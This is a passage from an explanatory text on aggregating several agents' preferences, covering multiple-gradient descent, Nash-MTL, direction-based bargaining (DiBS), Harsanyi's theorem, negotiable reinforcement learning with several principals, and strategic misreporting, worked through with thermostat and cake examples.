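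### Steps that help every agent

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm repeatedly takes a small step that lowers every agent's cost, until no such step exists. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, proved that it converges to a Pareto-stationary decision. In each round, the algorithm finds the shortest weighted average of the agents' gradients, g, and moves the decision along −g. As shown earlier, every agent's cost then falls at a rate of at least |g|², and at exactly that rate for agents with a positive weight in g. Huang and Chen equivalently describe −g as the step that maximizes the smallest improvement for any agent, minus a penalty for long steps.

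Suppose the thermostat starts at 30 degrees. The three gradients are 24, 20 and 10, so the shortest weighted average is 10, with all the weight on agent 3. With a step size of 0.1, the temperature falls to 29, then to 28.2, and approaches 25, where agent 3's gradient is zero. If the thermostat starts at 10 degrees instead, the gradients are −16, −20 and −30, so all the weight goes to agent 1 and the temperature rises towards 18. If it starts anywhere from 18 to 25 degrees, the shortest weighted average is zero and the algorithm stops at once.

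| Starting temperature | Final temperature | Final costs to agents 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 0, 4 and 49 |
| 21 | 21 | 9, 1 and 16 |
| 30 | 25 | 49, 25 and 0 |

The starting point therefore determines who gains. When the costs are squared distances, a weighted average of the gradients is twice the difference between the current decision and the same weighted average of the ideal points. The shortest such average gradient points directly away from the nearest point in the convex hull of the ideal points, so with small steps the algorithm moves in a straight line to the Pareto-optimal decision closest to where it started. In the printer example, it moves the printer from (3, 3) to (2, 2).

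Whether this is a defect depends on what the starting point represents. If it is an existing arrangement that any agent may insist on keeping, it acts as a disagreement point, and it makes sense to allow only changes that hurt nobody. But if somebody set the thermostat to 30 arbitrarily, there is no good reason for agent 3 to get its ideal temperature.

### Bargaining over each step

In 2022 Aviv Navon and colleagues proposed Nash-MTL, which applies Nash's rule to each step instead of to the final decision. "MTL" stands for multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once, and Nash-MTL treats each task as an agent. As Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, the agents bargain over a step of limited length, and each agent's gain is the fall in cost that its gradient predicts. If they disagree, the model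 does not change. The method takes the step with the largest product of gains.

With two agents, that step bisects the angle between their preferred directions, however steep their costs are. If the directions are exactly opposite, no step helps both agents and the method stops. Nash-MTL therefore also brings the thermostat close to 25 degrees if it starts at 30, and doesn't move it if it starts between 18 and 25.

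Hu and colleagues place Nash-MTL, multiple-gradient descent and ordinary gradient descent with equal weights in one family. Each method chooses the step that maximises a kind of average of the agents' gains, minus a penalty for the step's length. Equal weights use the ordinary average, Nash-MTL uses the geometric mean, and multiple-gradient descent uses the smallest gain. These correspond to the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian solutions from the previous section, applied one step at a time. Only equal weights would take the thermostat to 21 degrees from any start, because the other two methods don't allow a step that raises any agent's cost.

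Hu and colleagues also give a simple condition under which such methods converge. Let d be a weighted average of the gradients, with weights λ_k, and suppose that d·∇J_k is never negative, so that to first order a small step along −d raises no agent's cost. Then

|d|² = λ_1 d·∇J_1 + … + λ_N d·∇J_N ≤ d·∇J_1 + … + d·∇J_N,

because no weight exceeds 1 and no term is negative. A step along −d therefore lowers the total cost. If the gradient of the total cost changes by at most L times the distance moved, a step of size 1/L lowers the total by at least |d|²/(2L). When costs cannot be negative, the total cannot keep falling by a fixed amount, so d must shrink towards zero. The shortest average g is never longer than d, so it shrinks too. After T rounds, the smallest length of g so far is at most √(2LF/T), where F is the total cost at the start.

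Because this argument treats each step separately, a group can switch between methods from one round to the next. Hu and colleagues tried this with four methods, choosing at random or in rotation, and the decisions still approached Pareto-stationary points. Their theorem also does not need an assumption made in the original guarantee for Nash-MTL. According to Murthy and colleagues, that guarantee requires the agents' gradients to be linearly independent at every decision that is not Pareto stationary. Three agents choosing one thermostat setting can never meet this requirement, because their gradients are single numbers.

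### Noisy gradients

Noise affects multiple-gradient descent more than it affects a fixed weighted sum. Suppose two agents both have a gradient of 1, but each independently measures it as 0 or 2 with equal probability. Equal weights give the correct gradient on average. Multiple-gradient descent uses the shortest weighted average, which is 2 if both agents measure 2, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. Its average is therefore 0.5, half the true value.

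Huang and Chen show that, in the worst case, the error in the direction shrinks only with the square root of the error in the gradients, so measuring the gradients a hundred times more accurately may make the direction only ten times more accurate. With two agents, this happens when the gradients are nearly equal. Their method then switches to fixed weights, which changes the direction very little because the gradients already point in nearly the same direction. If the agents also use more data in each round, the squared length of g falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, whereas the earlier guarantee for the noisy algorithm was only about 1/T^(1/4). Their bound on the error in each direction covers only two agents.

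### Federated versions

In federated learning, a server can calculate the objectives' weights without seeing the devices' data. *A Momentum-Based Variance-Reduced Algorithm for Federated Multiobjective Optimization* (Zhao, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which every device starts a round with the same model and takes several local steps for each objective, correcting each step with gradient information from the previous round to reduce noise. The device then sends the server one average direction per objective. The server averages each objective's directions across devices, finds the shortest weighted average of the results, and uses it to update the shared model.

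Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of g after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/T^(2/3), compared with 1/√T for two earlier federated methods. Making it a hundred times smaller therefore takes about 1,000 times as many rounds with their method and about 10,000 times as many with the earlier ones. However, the messages each device sends in their method grow with the number of objectives, which FedCMOO, one of the earlier methods, can avoid.

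The agents here are the objectives, not the devices. The server averages the hospitals' directions with equal weights before applying multiple-gradient descent, so the method does not protect a hospital whose data differ from the others'. *A Multi-Objective Optimization framework for Decentralized Learning with coordination constraints* also averages the devices' costs equally, and it fixes the weight of a coordinator's objectives in advance instead of calculating it from the gradients.

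Hu and colleagues treat each device as an agent. Any one device can then block the others, which makes the method easy to sabotage. Suppose the room is at 15 degrees, where the three agents' gradients are −6, −10 and −20. If an intruder sends a gradient of 6, it cancels agent 1's −6, so the shortest weighted average is zero and the temperature stays at 15 degrees.

Their remedy is to cap the weights. If no weight may exceed 0.4, the shortest average in this example is −2, so the room warms up. In a test with ten devices that learned to classify images, one of the gradients the server received was a noisy reversal of a device's gradient. The cap substantially raised the devices' accuracy under this attack and made little difference when there was no attack. But if the intruder in the example reverses agent 3's gradient and sends 20, the cap fails, because weights of 0.28 on the intruder, 0.4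 on agent 1 and 0.32 on agent 2 still give an average of zero. With a cap, each step is also no longer guaranteed to help every agent.

### A mediator who asks simple questions

Negotiators may not be able to give a gradient, but they can compare two proposals. *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations* (Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen, 2001) presents a method for a mediator to help several parties reach a Pareto-optimal agreement without revealing their full preferences. It extends earlier two-party methods, including one in *How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model* (Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen, 1999).

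*Mediation Process Tasks in Preference Identification* describes two rounds of questions that a mediator asks, starting from a provisional agreement. In the first round, each party compares pairs of alternatives until the mediator knows that party's preferred direction. The mediator then calculates a direction that benefits everyone. In the second round, the parties compare alternatives along that direction to show how far each would like to go. *Mediation Process Reaching Joint Gain* explains that the mediator then asks whether they prefer a new candidate to the provisional agreement. If all of them do, the candidate replaces it and the process starts again.

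In the printer example, the mediator might suggest moving from (3, 3) diagonally towards (0, 0). The colleague at (0, 0) would like to move all the way there, while the other two would stop at (2, 2). That point could become the new provisional agreement.

Gupta and colleagues object that these methods can give unfair results, because they stop immediately if the parties have no joint gain to find. They also note that the 2001 method guarantees mutual improvement and convergence only for two parties. The fairness objection applies equally to multiple-gradient descent. In both cases, one can reply that parties who are free to keep the provisional agreement have no reason to accept anything worse.

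### Direction-based bargaining

Gupta and colleagues want a mediator to reach a balanced decision from any starting point, knowing only each agent's ideal point and its preferred direction at the current decision. Adding up the preferred directions, each with length 1, does not always achieve this. In the thermostat example, it leads to 20 degrees, the middle ideal point, because from either side of 20, two of the three agents want to move towards it. But if there are only two agents and they want to move in opposite directions, their unit directions cancel and the decision stays where it started.

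Their direction-based bargaining solution, or DiBS, multiplies each direction by the agent's distance from its ideal point. If w*_k is agent k's ideal point, each round changes the decision to

w − s Σ_k |w − w*_k| ∇J_k(w)/|∇J_k(w)|,

where s is the step size. An agent at its ideal point contributes nothing. The farther an agent is from its ideal point, the harder it pulls.

At 30 degrees, the three agents pull the temperature down with strengths of 12, 10 and 5. At 21 degrees, agents 1 and 2 pull it down with strengths of 3 and 1, and agent 3 pulls it up with a strength of 4. These pulls cancel, so DiBS settles at 21 degrees, the average of the ideal points, wherever it starts. DiBS also settles at the average from any starting point in other problems where the decision is a single number and each agent always wants to move towards its ideal point.

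When the decision consists of more than one number, DiBS can do better than averaging the ideal points. In the earlier example of two agents who set two dials, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which both agents find worse than (0.8, 0.2). The agents' preferred directions reflect which dial each cares about more. At (0.8, 0.2), these directions are exactly opposite and the agents are equally far from their ideal points, so DiBS can settle there.

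### Why directions cannot give the Nash solution

Gupta and colleagues show that no method based only on preferred directions can find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in every convex problem. Suppose two agents must choose a number x between 0 and 1. Their costs are x² and (x − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 if they fail to agree. By symmetry, both solutions are x = 1/2.

Now replace agent 1's cost by its square, x⁴. Agent 1 still prefers smaller numbers, and its disagreement cost is still 1. The Nash solution maximises (1 − x⁴)(1 − (x − 1)²), and setting the derivative to zero gives

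3x⁵ − 5x⁴ − x + 1 = 0,

so x is about 0.596. Each agent's largest possible gain is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes the gains equal. This requires x⁴ = (x − 1)², or x² = 1 − x, which gives about 0.618.

A mediator who sees only directions cannot distinguish these two problems, because in both, agent 1 wants to move towards 0 and agent 2 towards 1. The mediator must therefore reach the same decision for both, which is wrong for at least one of them. DiBS chooses 1/2 for both, because the distances x and 1 − x are equal there.

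Gupta and colleagues count this invariance as an advantage. A cost function may be only a rough model of an agent's preferences, or the agent may have exaggerated it, and such distortions should not change the outcome if they leave the agent's ranking of decisions intact. This argument is persuasive when the numbers are unreliable. But if x⁴ is correct, the agent hardly minds small departures from 0. A group that knows this may have good reason to choose a number above 1/2, but DiBS cannot take that information into account.

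### Convergence and axioms

If DiBS converges to a decision, the agents' pulls there add up to zero. Agent k's pull is its gradient multiplied by |w − w*_k|/|∇J_k(w)|, so the decision is Pareto stationary with weights proportional to these factors. It is also Pareto optimal if the costs are strictly convex.

Gupta and colleagues state that DiBS converges from any starting point if the costs are smooth and strongly convex, all Pareto-optimal decisions lie strictly inside the feasible set, and the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Their proof has a gap because it relies on the claim that when the decision shifts slightly, the change in each agent's pull opposes the shift, but they check this only for shifts along the agent's gradient or at right angles to it. The claim fails for some other shifts when a cost is much steeper in one direction than another. For an agent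 with cost x² + 100y², it fails for a move from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.04), where the downward pull weakens slightly even though y has increased. DiBS may still converge in such cases, but this proof does not establish it.

Murthy and colleagues prove a weaker result for nonconvex costs. If the decisions stay within a bounded region, DiBS repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to some Pareto-stationary decision, although it might keep moving away in between.

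DiBS also satisfies symmetry, since exchanging the agents' names does not change the sum of their pulls. Gupta and colleagues add that it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if the pulls cancel at only one decision. Independence depends on their assumption about the boundary, which keeps every ideal point available. If a fault prevents the thermostat from going above 22 degrees, 22 becomes agent 3's best available temperature. The average of 18, 20 and 22 is 20, so the DiBS solution moves from 21 to 20 degrees even though 21 is still possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a similar problem, described in the previous section.

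### Experiments with formations and portfolios

In the first experiment by Gupta and colleagues, ten agents choose their positions in a plane. Each wants to be near the centre, fairly close to agents in its own group and farther from agents in the other group. The shared decision is the list of all ten positions. DiBS, the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution all produced reasonable formations. DiBS kept the agents slightly nearer to the centre, while the other two gave slightly more weight to keeping groups together.

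The researchers then distorted one group's costs by squaring them while keeping their original signs. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky formations changed completely and favoured that group, while the DiBS formation stayed balanced. DiBS was already mathematically guaranteed to be unaffected by the distortion, but the experiment also gives an example of it working with nonconvex costs, which the original convergence theorem does not cover.

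The second experiment tested whether yes-or-no answers could replace exact directions. Simulated investors divided a shared fund among 5, 10, 20 or 50 stocks, with 100 random scenarios for each number of stocks. The investors differed in their attitudes to risk and in how much price history they considered, from five days to eight years. In every round, the mediator estimated each investor's preferred direction using between 1 and 10,000 comparisons of two portfolios.

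More comparisons brought the result closer to the one that DiBS reached with exact directions, and larger numbers of stocks required more comparisons. Even with far fewer comparisons than stocks, the median result was closer to that target than the starting portfolio was, although this is a weak standard. The procedure could run for up to 1,000 rounds, so at 100 comparisons per round an investor might have to answer 100,000 questions. That is too many for a person, though a program that represents the investor could answer them.

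### DiBS for training one model on several tasks

Murthy and colleagues adapt DiBS to multi-task learning, where finding each task's ideal point would require training a separate model. They instead treat each ideal point as lying a fixed small distance away in the task's preferred direction. All the distances are therefore equal at the start of each round, and the simplest version adds the unit directions.

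They tested this version on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, distorting the reward for one task at a time. The table shows the average share of tasks the robot completed. The FAMO method adjusts the weights to help the task that is improving least.

| Method | No distortion | "Reach" distorted | "Window open" distorted | "Peg insert" distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85% | 48% | 20% | 23% |
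| FAMO | 92% | 70% | 83% | 57% |
| Nash-MTL | 97% | training failed | training failed | training failed |
| One-step DiBS | 89% | 85% | 92% | 70% |

One-step DiBS performed best under the distortions, though Nash-MTL was better without them. These results provide little evidence about weighting directions by distance, because one-step DiBS simply sums the unit directions, a method Gupta and colleagues had rejected as unfair. The versions with several small steps per round have the same weakness, because they also stop if the unit directions cancel at the start of a round.

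Nash-MTL's failures are surprising because, in theory, such distortions do not affect its steps either. At any decision, a smooth, increasing distortion of an agent's cost only multiplies the gradient of that cost by a positive number. This multiplies the product of gains by the same number and leaves the best step unchanged. The failures probably come from approximations in the calculation or from the way the robot learns. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that distorting a reward can change the order of the training costs.

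### Distances and ideal points

DiBS avoids comparing the agents' costs by comparing distances between decisions. Gupta and colleagues point out that all the agents share the same decision space, but the group still has to choose how to measure distances in it. Suppose two friends are choosing a cycling speed, and one prefers 10 kilometres per hour and the other 30. DiBS gives 20. If they describe the same preferences as 6 and 2 minutes per kilometre, DiBS gives 4 minutes per kilometre, which is 15 kilometres per hour. The Nash solution is the same in both units because it depends only on the costs. When a decision combines different quantities, such as a price and a delivery date, the group must also decide how many euros count as much as one day.

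Like the utilitarian solution, DiBS ignores the disagreement costs, so it can propose a decision that some agent would reject.

Finally, the mediator needs to know the agents' true ideal points. Agent 3 gains nothing by multiplying its cost by ten, but it can gain by claiming to prefer a warmer room than it does. If the thermostat can be set to 37 degrees, and agent 3 reports that as its ideal and answers every question accordingly, the average of the reported ideal points becomes 25, the temperature agent 3 actually wants.

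## Agents who also hold different beliefs

The agents in the thermostat example disagree about the best temperature, but they all expect a dial set to 21 to produce 21 degrees. When a decision has uncertain effects, agents may also disagree about what will happen, and minimizing a weighted sum of their costs with fixed weights can then leave all of them worse off than necessary. Most work on this subject uses utilities, which are costs with the sign reversed, so agents want to make them large.

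### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for weighted sums comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns an observer who ranks options on a group's behalf, and it has four premises:

- Each agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
- The observer also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The agents and the observer all use the same probabilities.
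- The Pareto condition: if every agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, so does the observer, and if some agent also strictly prefers A, the observer strictly prefers A.

Together they imply that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, plus a constant, with positive weights.

If each agent has the same expected utility under two lotteries, every agent is indifferent between them, so the observer is too. The observer's expected utility therefore depends only on the agents' expected utilities. When a coin toss decides between two lotteries, everyone's expected utility, including the observer's, is the average of its values for the two, and other odds give the corresponding weighted average. Only a weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities, plus a constant, averages this way for all odds, so the observer's expected utility must have this form. The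 strict part of the Pareto condition then lets us choose positive weights.

An earlier section showed that when costs are convex, each Pareto-optimal decision minimises some weighted sum of the agents' costs. Harsanyi's conclusion is stronger because a single set of weights produces the observer's entire ranking.

The premises rule out some attractive alternatives. In the example of the two friends and three cafés, an observer who minimises the expected length of the longer walk prefers the middle café (6 minutes) to a coin toss between the outer two (10 minutes). This violates the Pareto condition, because both friends prefer the toss, which gives each an expected walk of 5 minutes. An observer who minimises the larger of the two expected walks avoids that problem but ranks the toss above both outer cafés. This violates the second premise, because expected utility requires a toss between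 two equally good options to be exactly as good as either. Peter Diamond objected to this requirement in 1967, since a group may reasonably think a coin toss is fairer than simply picking a winner.

### What the utilities and weights measure

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the theorem but deny that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The utilities in the theorem represent an agent's preferences between lotteries and may not measure how well off the agent is.

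Suppose that well-being is measured on a common scale, and that two agents each rank lotteries by the expected square root of their own well-being. One option gives them levels of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first option has higher total well-being (100 against 72), but the second has a higher sum of utilities (12 against 10). An observer who weights the two agents' utilities equally satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and chooses the second option, but a utilitarian would choose the first.

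The weights are also hard to interpret because, as with weighted sums of costs, they depend on the units of the agents' utilities. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts this and concludes that the theorem supports at most weighted utilitarianism.

On the first point, however, Greaves defends Harsanyi. Early utilitarians such as Bentham could say that one outcome was better for a person than another, but they had no precise account of how much better. If "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory supplied one, Harsanyi made a vague idea precise in one reasonable way rather than confusing two quantities. Sen answers that people can judge the size of gains and losses by introspection, without considering lotteries. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that Broome and Risse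 had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still finds their proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

A group that only needs a consistent way to decide can largely ignore this dispute, because the theorem constrains its ranking whatever the utilities measure. The dispute matters when someone defends a decision by claiming that it produces the most well-being.

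### When the probabilities differ

Suppose two agents must divide one unit of a good, and each agent's utility equals the size of its share. Before they divide it, a light will turn either red or blue. Agent 1 is 90% sure it will turn red, and agent 2 is 90% sure it will turn blue.

An equal split is worth 0.5 to each agent. If they instead agree that agent 1 gets everything after red and agent 2 gets everything after blue, each expects 0.9 by its own probabilities, so this bet dominates the equal split. The expectations add up to 1.8, although there is only one unit to share. If both agents gave red the same probability q, they would expect q and 1 − q, which add up to 1, so they could not both gain from the bet.

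An observer who combines the agents' views into one probability and one fixed weighted sum cannot represent both agents fairly. If the weights are equal, the observer is indifferent between all divisions of the good, so does not prefer the bet. If agent 1 has more weight, the observer wants agent 1 to have everything after either signal. Yet both agents would welcome a change that gives agent 1 slightly more after red and takes away almost nine times that amount after blue. To approve all such changes, the observer must give red a probability of at least 0.9. The observer then favours agent 1's interests and is at least as confident of red as agent 1 is, while agent 2 has no influence.

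Results by Hylland and Zeckhauser and by Philippe Mongin show that the Pareto principle leads to dictatorship when agents with different beliefs maximise expected utility and the observer must do so too. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts these results and proves a similar one for a broader class of preferences, including those of agents who consider several probability estimates at once.

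### Priorities that shift with the evidence

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers a machine that acts over time for several agents, called principals, such as a couple who share a domestic robot or two countries that share a powerful AI system. The principals choose the machine's policy before it starts. Each judges the policy by its own beliefs, so nobody has to merge them.

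The machine can choose between policies at random, so the achievable combinations of expected utilities form a convex set. By the supporting-hyperplane argument from earlier, every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises

π_1 E_1[U_1] + π_2 E_2[U_2]

for some non-negative weights, where E_k is an expectation by principal k's own beliefs. Conversely, any policy that maximises this sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal.

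Critch then works out what such a policy does at each step. Let o be the machine's observations so far and a its past actions. It chooses its next action x to maximise

π_1 P_1(o | a) E_1[U_1 | o, a, x] + π_2 P_2(o | a) E_2[U_2 | o, a, x].

Here P_k(o | a) is the probability that principal k originally gave to those observations, assuming those actions. The expectations depend on what the machine will do later, so we solve for the policy backwards from the last step.

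The formula is easiest to derive for one observation followed by one action. Principal k's expected utility at the start is the sum, over possible observations, of k's probability for the observation times k's expected utility after it. The weighted sum of the two principals' expected utilities therefore has a separate part for each observation, and the machine can maximise each part independently. The part for observation o is the expression above.

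The machine thus multiplies each agent's weight by the probability that agent gave to what happened. In the example, equal weights of 0.5 become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 after red. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1, so agent 1 gets the whole good. If there were several signals, and each agent made the same 90% forecast each time, the weights would change as follows.

| Signals so far | Agent 1's weight | Agent 2's weight |
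|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Red, red | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| Red, blue | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent with a higher weight may still get only part of the good. If each agent's utility were the logarithm of its share, the optimal split would give each agent a share equal to its weight, so after red agent 1 would get 90% of the good and agent 2 would get 10%. The split also depends on the starting weights, which the principals might settle by bargaining. In the original example, agent 2 gets the whole good even after red if agent 1's starting weight is below 0.1.

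The weights change by the same arithmetic as probabilities under Bayes' rule. Desai, Critch and Russell explain this in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* with an imaginary coin that decides at the start whose beliefs and utility are correct. The weights are the machine's probabilities for the two results of the toss, and it updates them as evidence arrives. If the principals have identical beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the proportions never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

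In the example with the light, a machine with fixed equal weights scores all divisions equally, so it could still carry out the bet by breaking ties according to the signal. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example where this is impossible. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Because they disagree, giving the whole cake to whoever is right is worth 27 to each in expectation, compared with 20 for sharing it. But a machine with fixed weights gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is at least 2/3, and gives it to Bob only if her weight is at most 1/3, so no fixed weight allows both.

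Desai and colleagues also simulated a machine on a small grid. Its two principals wanted it to reach different squares and disagreed about whether its movements were predictable or partly random. As the theory predicts, the machine came to favour the principal whose model fitted its observations better.

All these results make the strong assumption that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If agent 1 learns that agent 2 is 90% sure of blue, it may become less sure of red because it suspects that agent 2 has seen something relevant. Critch suggests that principals might trade information for weight, but leaves open how to design such a procedure.

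### Spurious unanimity

Both agents want the bet on the light, but at least one of them has a badly mistaken forecast. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, that such agreement gives an observer no reason to approve of what the agents want. In one example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The others treasure it and expect the bridge to leave it intact.

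Mongin argues that an observer needs reasons to prefer one option to another, and that a preference is not itself a reason. The observer must therefore look at people's reasons for their preferences. Because those reasons conflict here, the unanimous vote cannot justify building the bridge, though this does not show that building it is wrong.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of a duel between two gentlemen. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each is 85% sure of winning, both prefer to fight, because each has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1. But their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins, so if they shared the same belief about who would win, at least one would have a negative expected utility and refuse.

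The cake bet is also wasteful in this sense, because it leaves the winner with a utility of 30 and the loser with 0, whereas sharing the cake would give them 40 in total. The bet on the light only transfers the good from one agent to the other.

One reply is that the principals do not need an observer's approval. If each could get something it values at 0.6 by refusing to share a machine, neither will accept an equal split worth 0.5, but both will accept a bet that each values at 0.9. Critch wants to make cooperation attractive enough that countries or companies do not build competing systems instead, and that depends on how each party sees the agreement when it signs. This is a good reason to offer the bet, but it does not answer Mongin's question of whether an outsider should endorse it.

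Another reply is that Mongin's argument would apply to too many agreements, since people who trade usually have different reasons for trading. Mongin partly accepts this and applies the argument to some choices without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. If some people support it only for the first effect and others only for the second, Mongin still regards their agreement as spurious. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, instead distinguish differences in taste from differences in belief. If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, exchanging them is a real improvement for both, because tastes, unlike beliefs, cannot be mistaken. This position seems more defensible because it explains what is wrong with the duel without casting doubt on ordinary trade.

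### Restricted Pareto conditions

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the Pareto condition only when all the agents agree on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. They prove that the observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, and that the observer's probabilities must be a weighted sum of the agents' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. Further conditions ensure that none of the weights is negative.

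With equal weights, an observer gives each colour of cake a probability of 0.5. The bet is then worth 15 to each person and sharing is worth 20, so the observer shares the cake, whereas Critch's machine would carry out the bet.

The two approaches are closer than this suggests, because both give more weight to the beliefs of an agent who forecasts well. Suppose there will be two signals, and each agent treats them as independent, with its usual 90% forecast for both. The averaged probability of two reds is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and that of a first red is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees a first red should therefore give a second red a probability of 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. Averaging the agents' forecasts with equal weights again would give only 0.5, so the observer must now weight them by 0.9 and 0.1, exactly as Critch's machine does. But the machine also shifts the weights on utilities,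 while the observer leaves those unchanged, so an agent who forecasts badly has as strong a claim to the cake as before.

Averaging probabilities can still give the wrong answer when agents have private information. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains mostly black balls, look at it and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white, and both people happen to draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each gives a probability of only 10% that an even number of white balls was drawn. An observer who knows the set-up can infer from these reports that both drew white and the number is certainly even, but averaging the reports would give 10%. The problem disappears in this example if the two people hear each other's reports and revise their own, so a group should share information before averaging.

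The no-betting condition of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler is less demanding. A change counts as an improvement if everyone it affects prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared belief, even one that none of them holds. The condition excludes the bet on the light, but allows many deals between people who disagree. For example, suppose Agnes thinks her company has a 90% chance of success, and Barry thinks it has a 30% chance. Success would earn 10 million dollars, and failure would lose the 1 million invested. Barry puts up the money in return for half the profit. The deal meets the condition because both would want it even if they agreed on 30%. Barry would expect to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million, and Agnes would risk none of her own money.

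Fewer decisions are dominated under this condition, so the group has more options to choose from. In the example with the light, the equal split is no longer dominated, but the bet isn't dominated either. A group that wants to rule out bets altogether needs another principle.

Restricting the condition is also harder when agents don't have exact probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that a version of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting the agents' tastes even when they all consider the same set of probabilities possible.

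### After the signal

Once the light has turned red, agent 2 gets nothing from an agreement that it valued at 0.9. The agreement is still Pareto optimal, because anything agent 2 gained would come at agent 1's expense. Agent 1 therefore has no reason to renegotiate, but agent 2 now has a strong incentive to try to escape. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

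If neither principal can alter the machine or withdraw from the agreement, it makes no difference whether agent 2 changes its mind. In practice, principals usually keep some control, but Critch and Russell leave that case for future work. The temptation to interfere may also grow over time. With the forecasts in the example, each red signal multiplies the ratio of the weights by nine, so five reds in a row leave agent 1 with 59,049 times the weight of agent 2. Agent 2 can still believe its forecasts were right and regard the five reds as bad luck.

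The agents can protect the agreement by making the bet smaller. Suppose either agent could walk out after the signal and secure 0.3 of the good. If the agreement gives 0.7 to the agent the signal favours and 0.3 to the other, neither gains by walking out. Each expects 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, which is less than the 0.9 expected from betting the whole good but more than the 0.5 from an equal split. If either agent could secure half of the good by walking out, only an equal split would keep both in the agreement.

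People may also reject the rule at the outset. One referee of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, whose review NIPS (2018) published, doubted that human principals would insist on Pareto optimality here, because people often prefer a fair result to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The referee also thought that principals might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the machine to use.

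## Agents who misreport their costs

Groups often have to rely on agents to report their own costs. Suppose the three agents with the thermostat agree to minimise the sum of their squared distances, so they set the temperature to the average of their reported ideal points. Honest reports of 18, 20 and 25 give 21 degrees. If agent 3 reports 34 instead, the average rises to 24 degrees, and agent 3's true cost falls from 16 to 1. Agent 1's cost rises from 9 to 36, and agent 2's from 1 to 16.

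The new setting is still Pareto optimal, because it lies between 18 and 25 degrees, so checking for Pareto optimality would not expose the lie. But its true total cost is 53, compared with 26 for the setting the rule was meant to select. Banning implausible ideal points would not prevent this, because Agent 3 could report its true ideal point and a cost ten times too large, which also leads to 24 degrees. Priority averaging, the method of Blondin and Hale, can be manipulated in a similar way, because an agent can claim nearly all the priority for its own cost.

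Moderate agents can gain from lying too. If the others are honest, agent 2 gets 20 degrees by reporting 17. Lies can also backfire. Agent 3 might report 40 because it expects the others to understate their ideal points. If they report honestly instead, the temperature will be 26 degrees, which is worse for everyone than 25.

A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report.

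### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Few rules are strategy-proof. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the central result in the 1970s, for rules that always select a single decision without using chance. As *Nash and dominant strategy implementation* (Laffont and Maskin, 1982) states it, if the agents may have any preferences and such a rule can select at least three different decisions, the rule is strategy-proof only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one agent always gets its favourite among the decisions the rule can select.

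An agent can sometimes get a better outcome by misreporting its preferences. For example, five colleagues vote on a café, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Two vote for café A and two for café B. The fifth likes café C best and B second. If the fifth votes honestly for C, A wins the tie-break, so the fifth does better by voting for B, which then wins.

With only two cafés, majority voting would be strategy-proof. Drawing lots to decide who sets the thermostat would also be strategy-proof, since the winner has no reason to choose anything but its ideal point. But the lottery is a poor way to choose a temperature, because the three agents' expected costs would be about 17.7, 9.7 and 24.7, compared with 9, 1 and 16 at 21 degrees.

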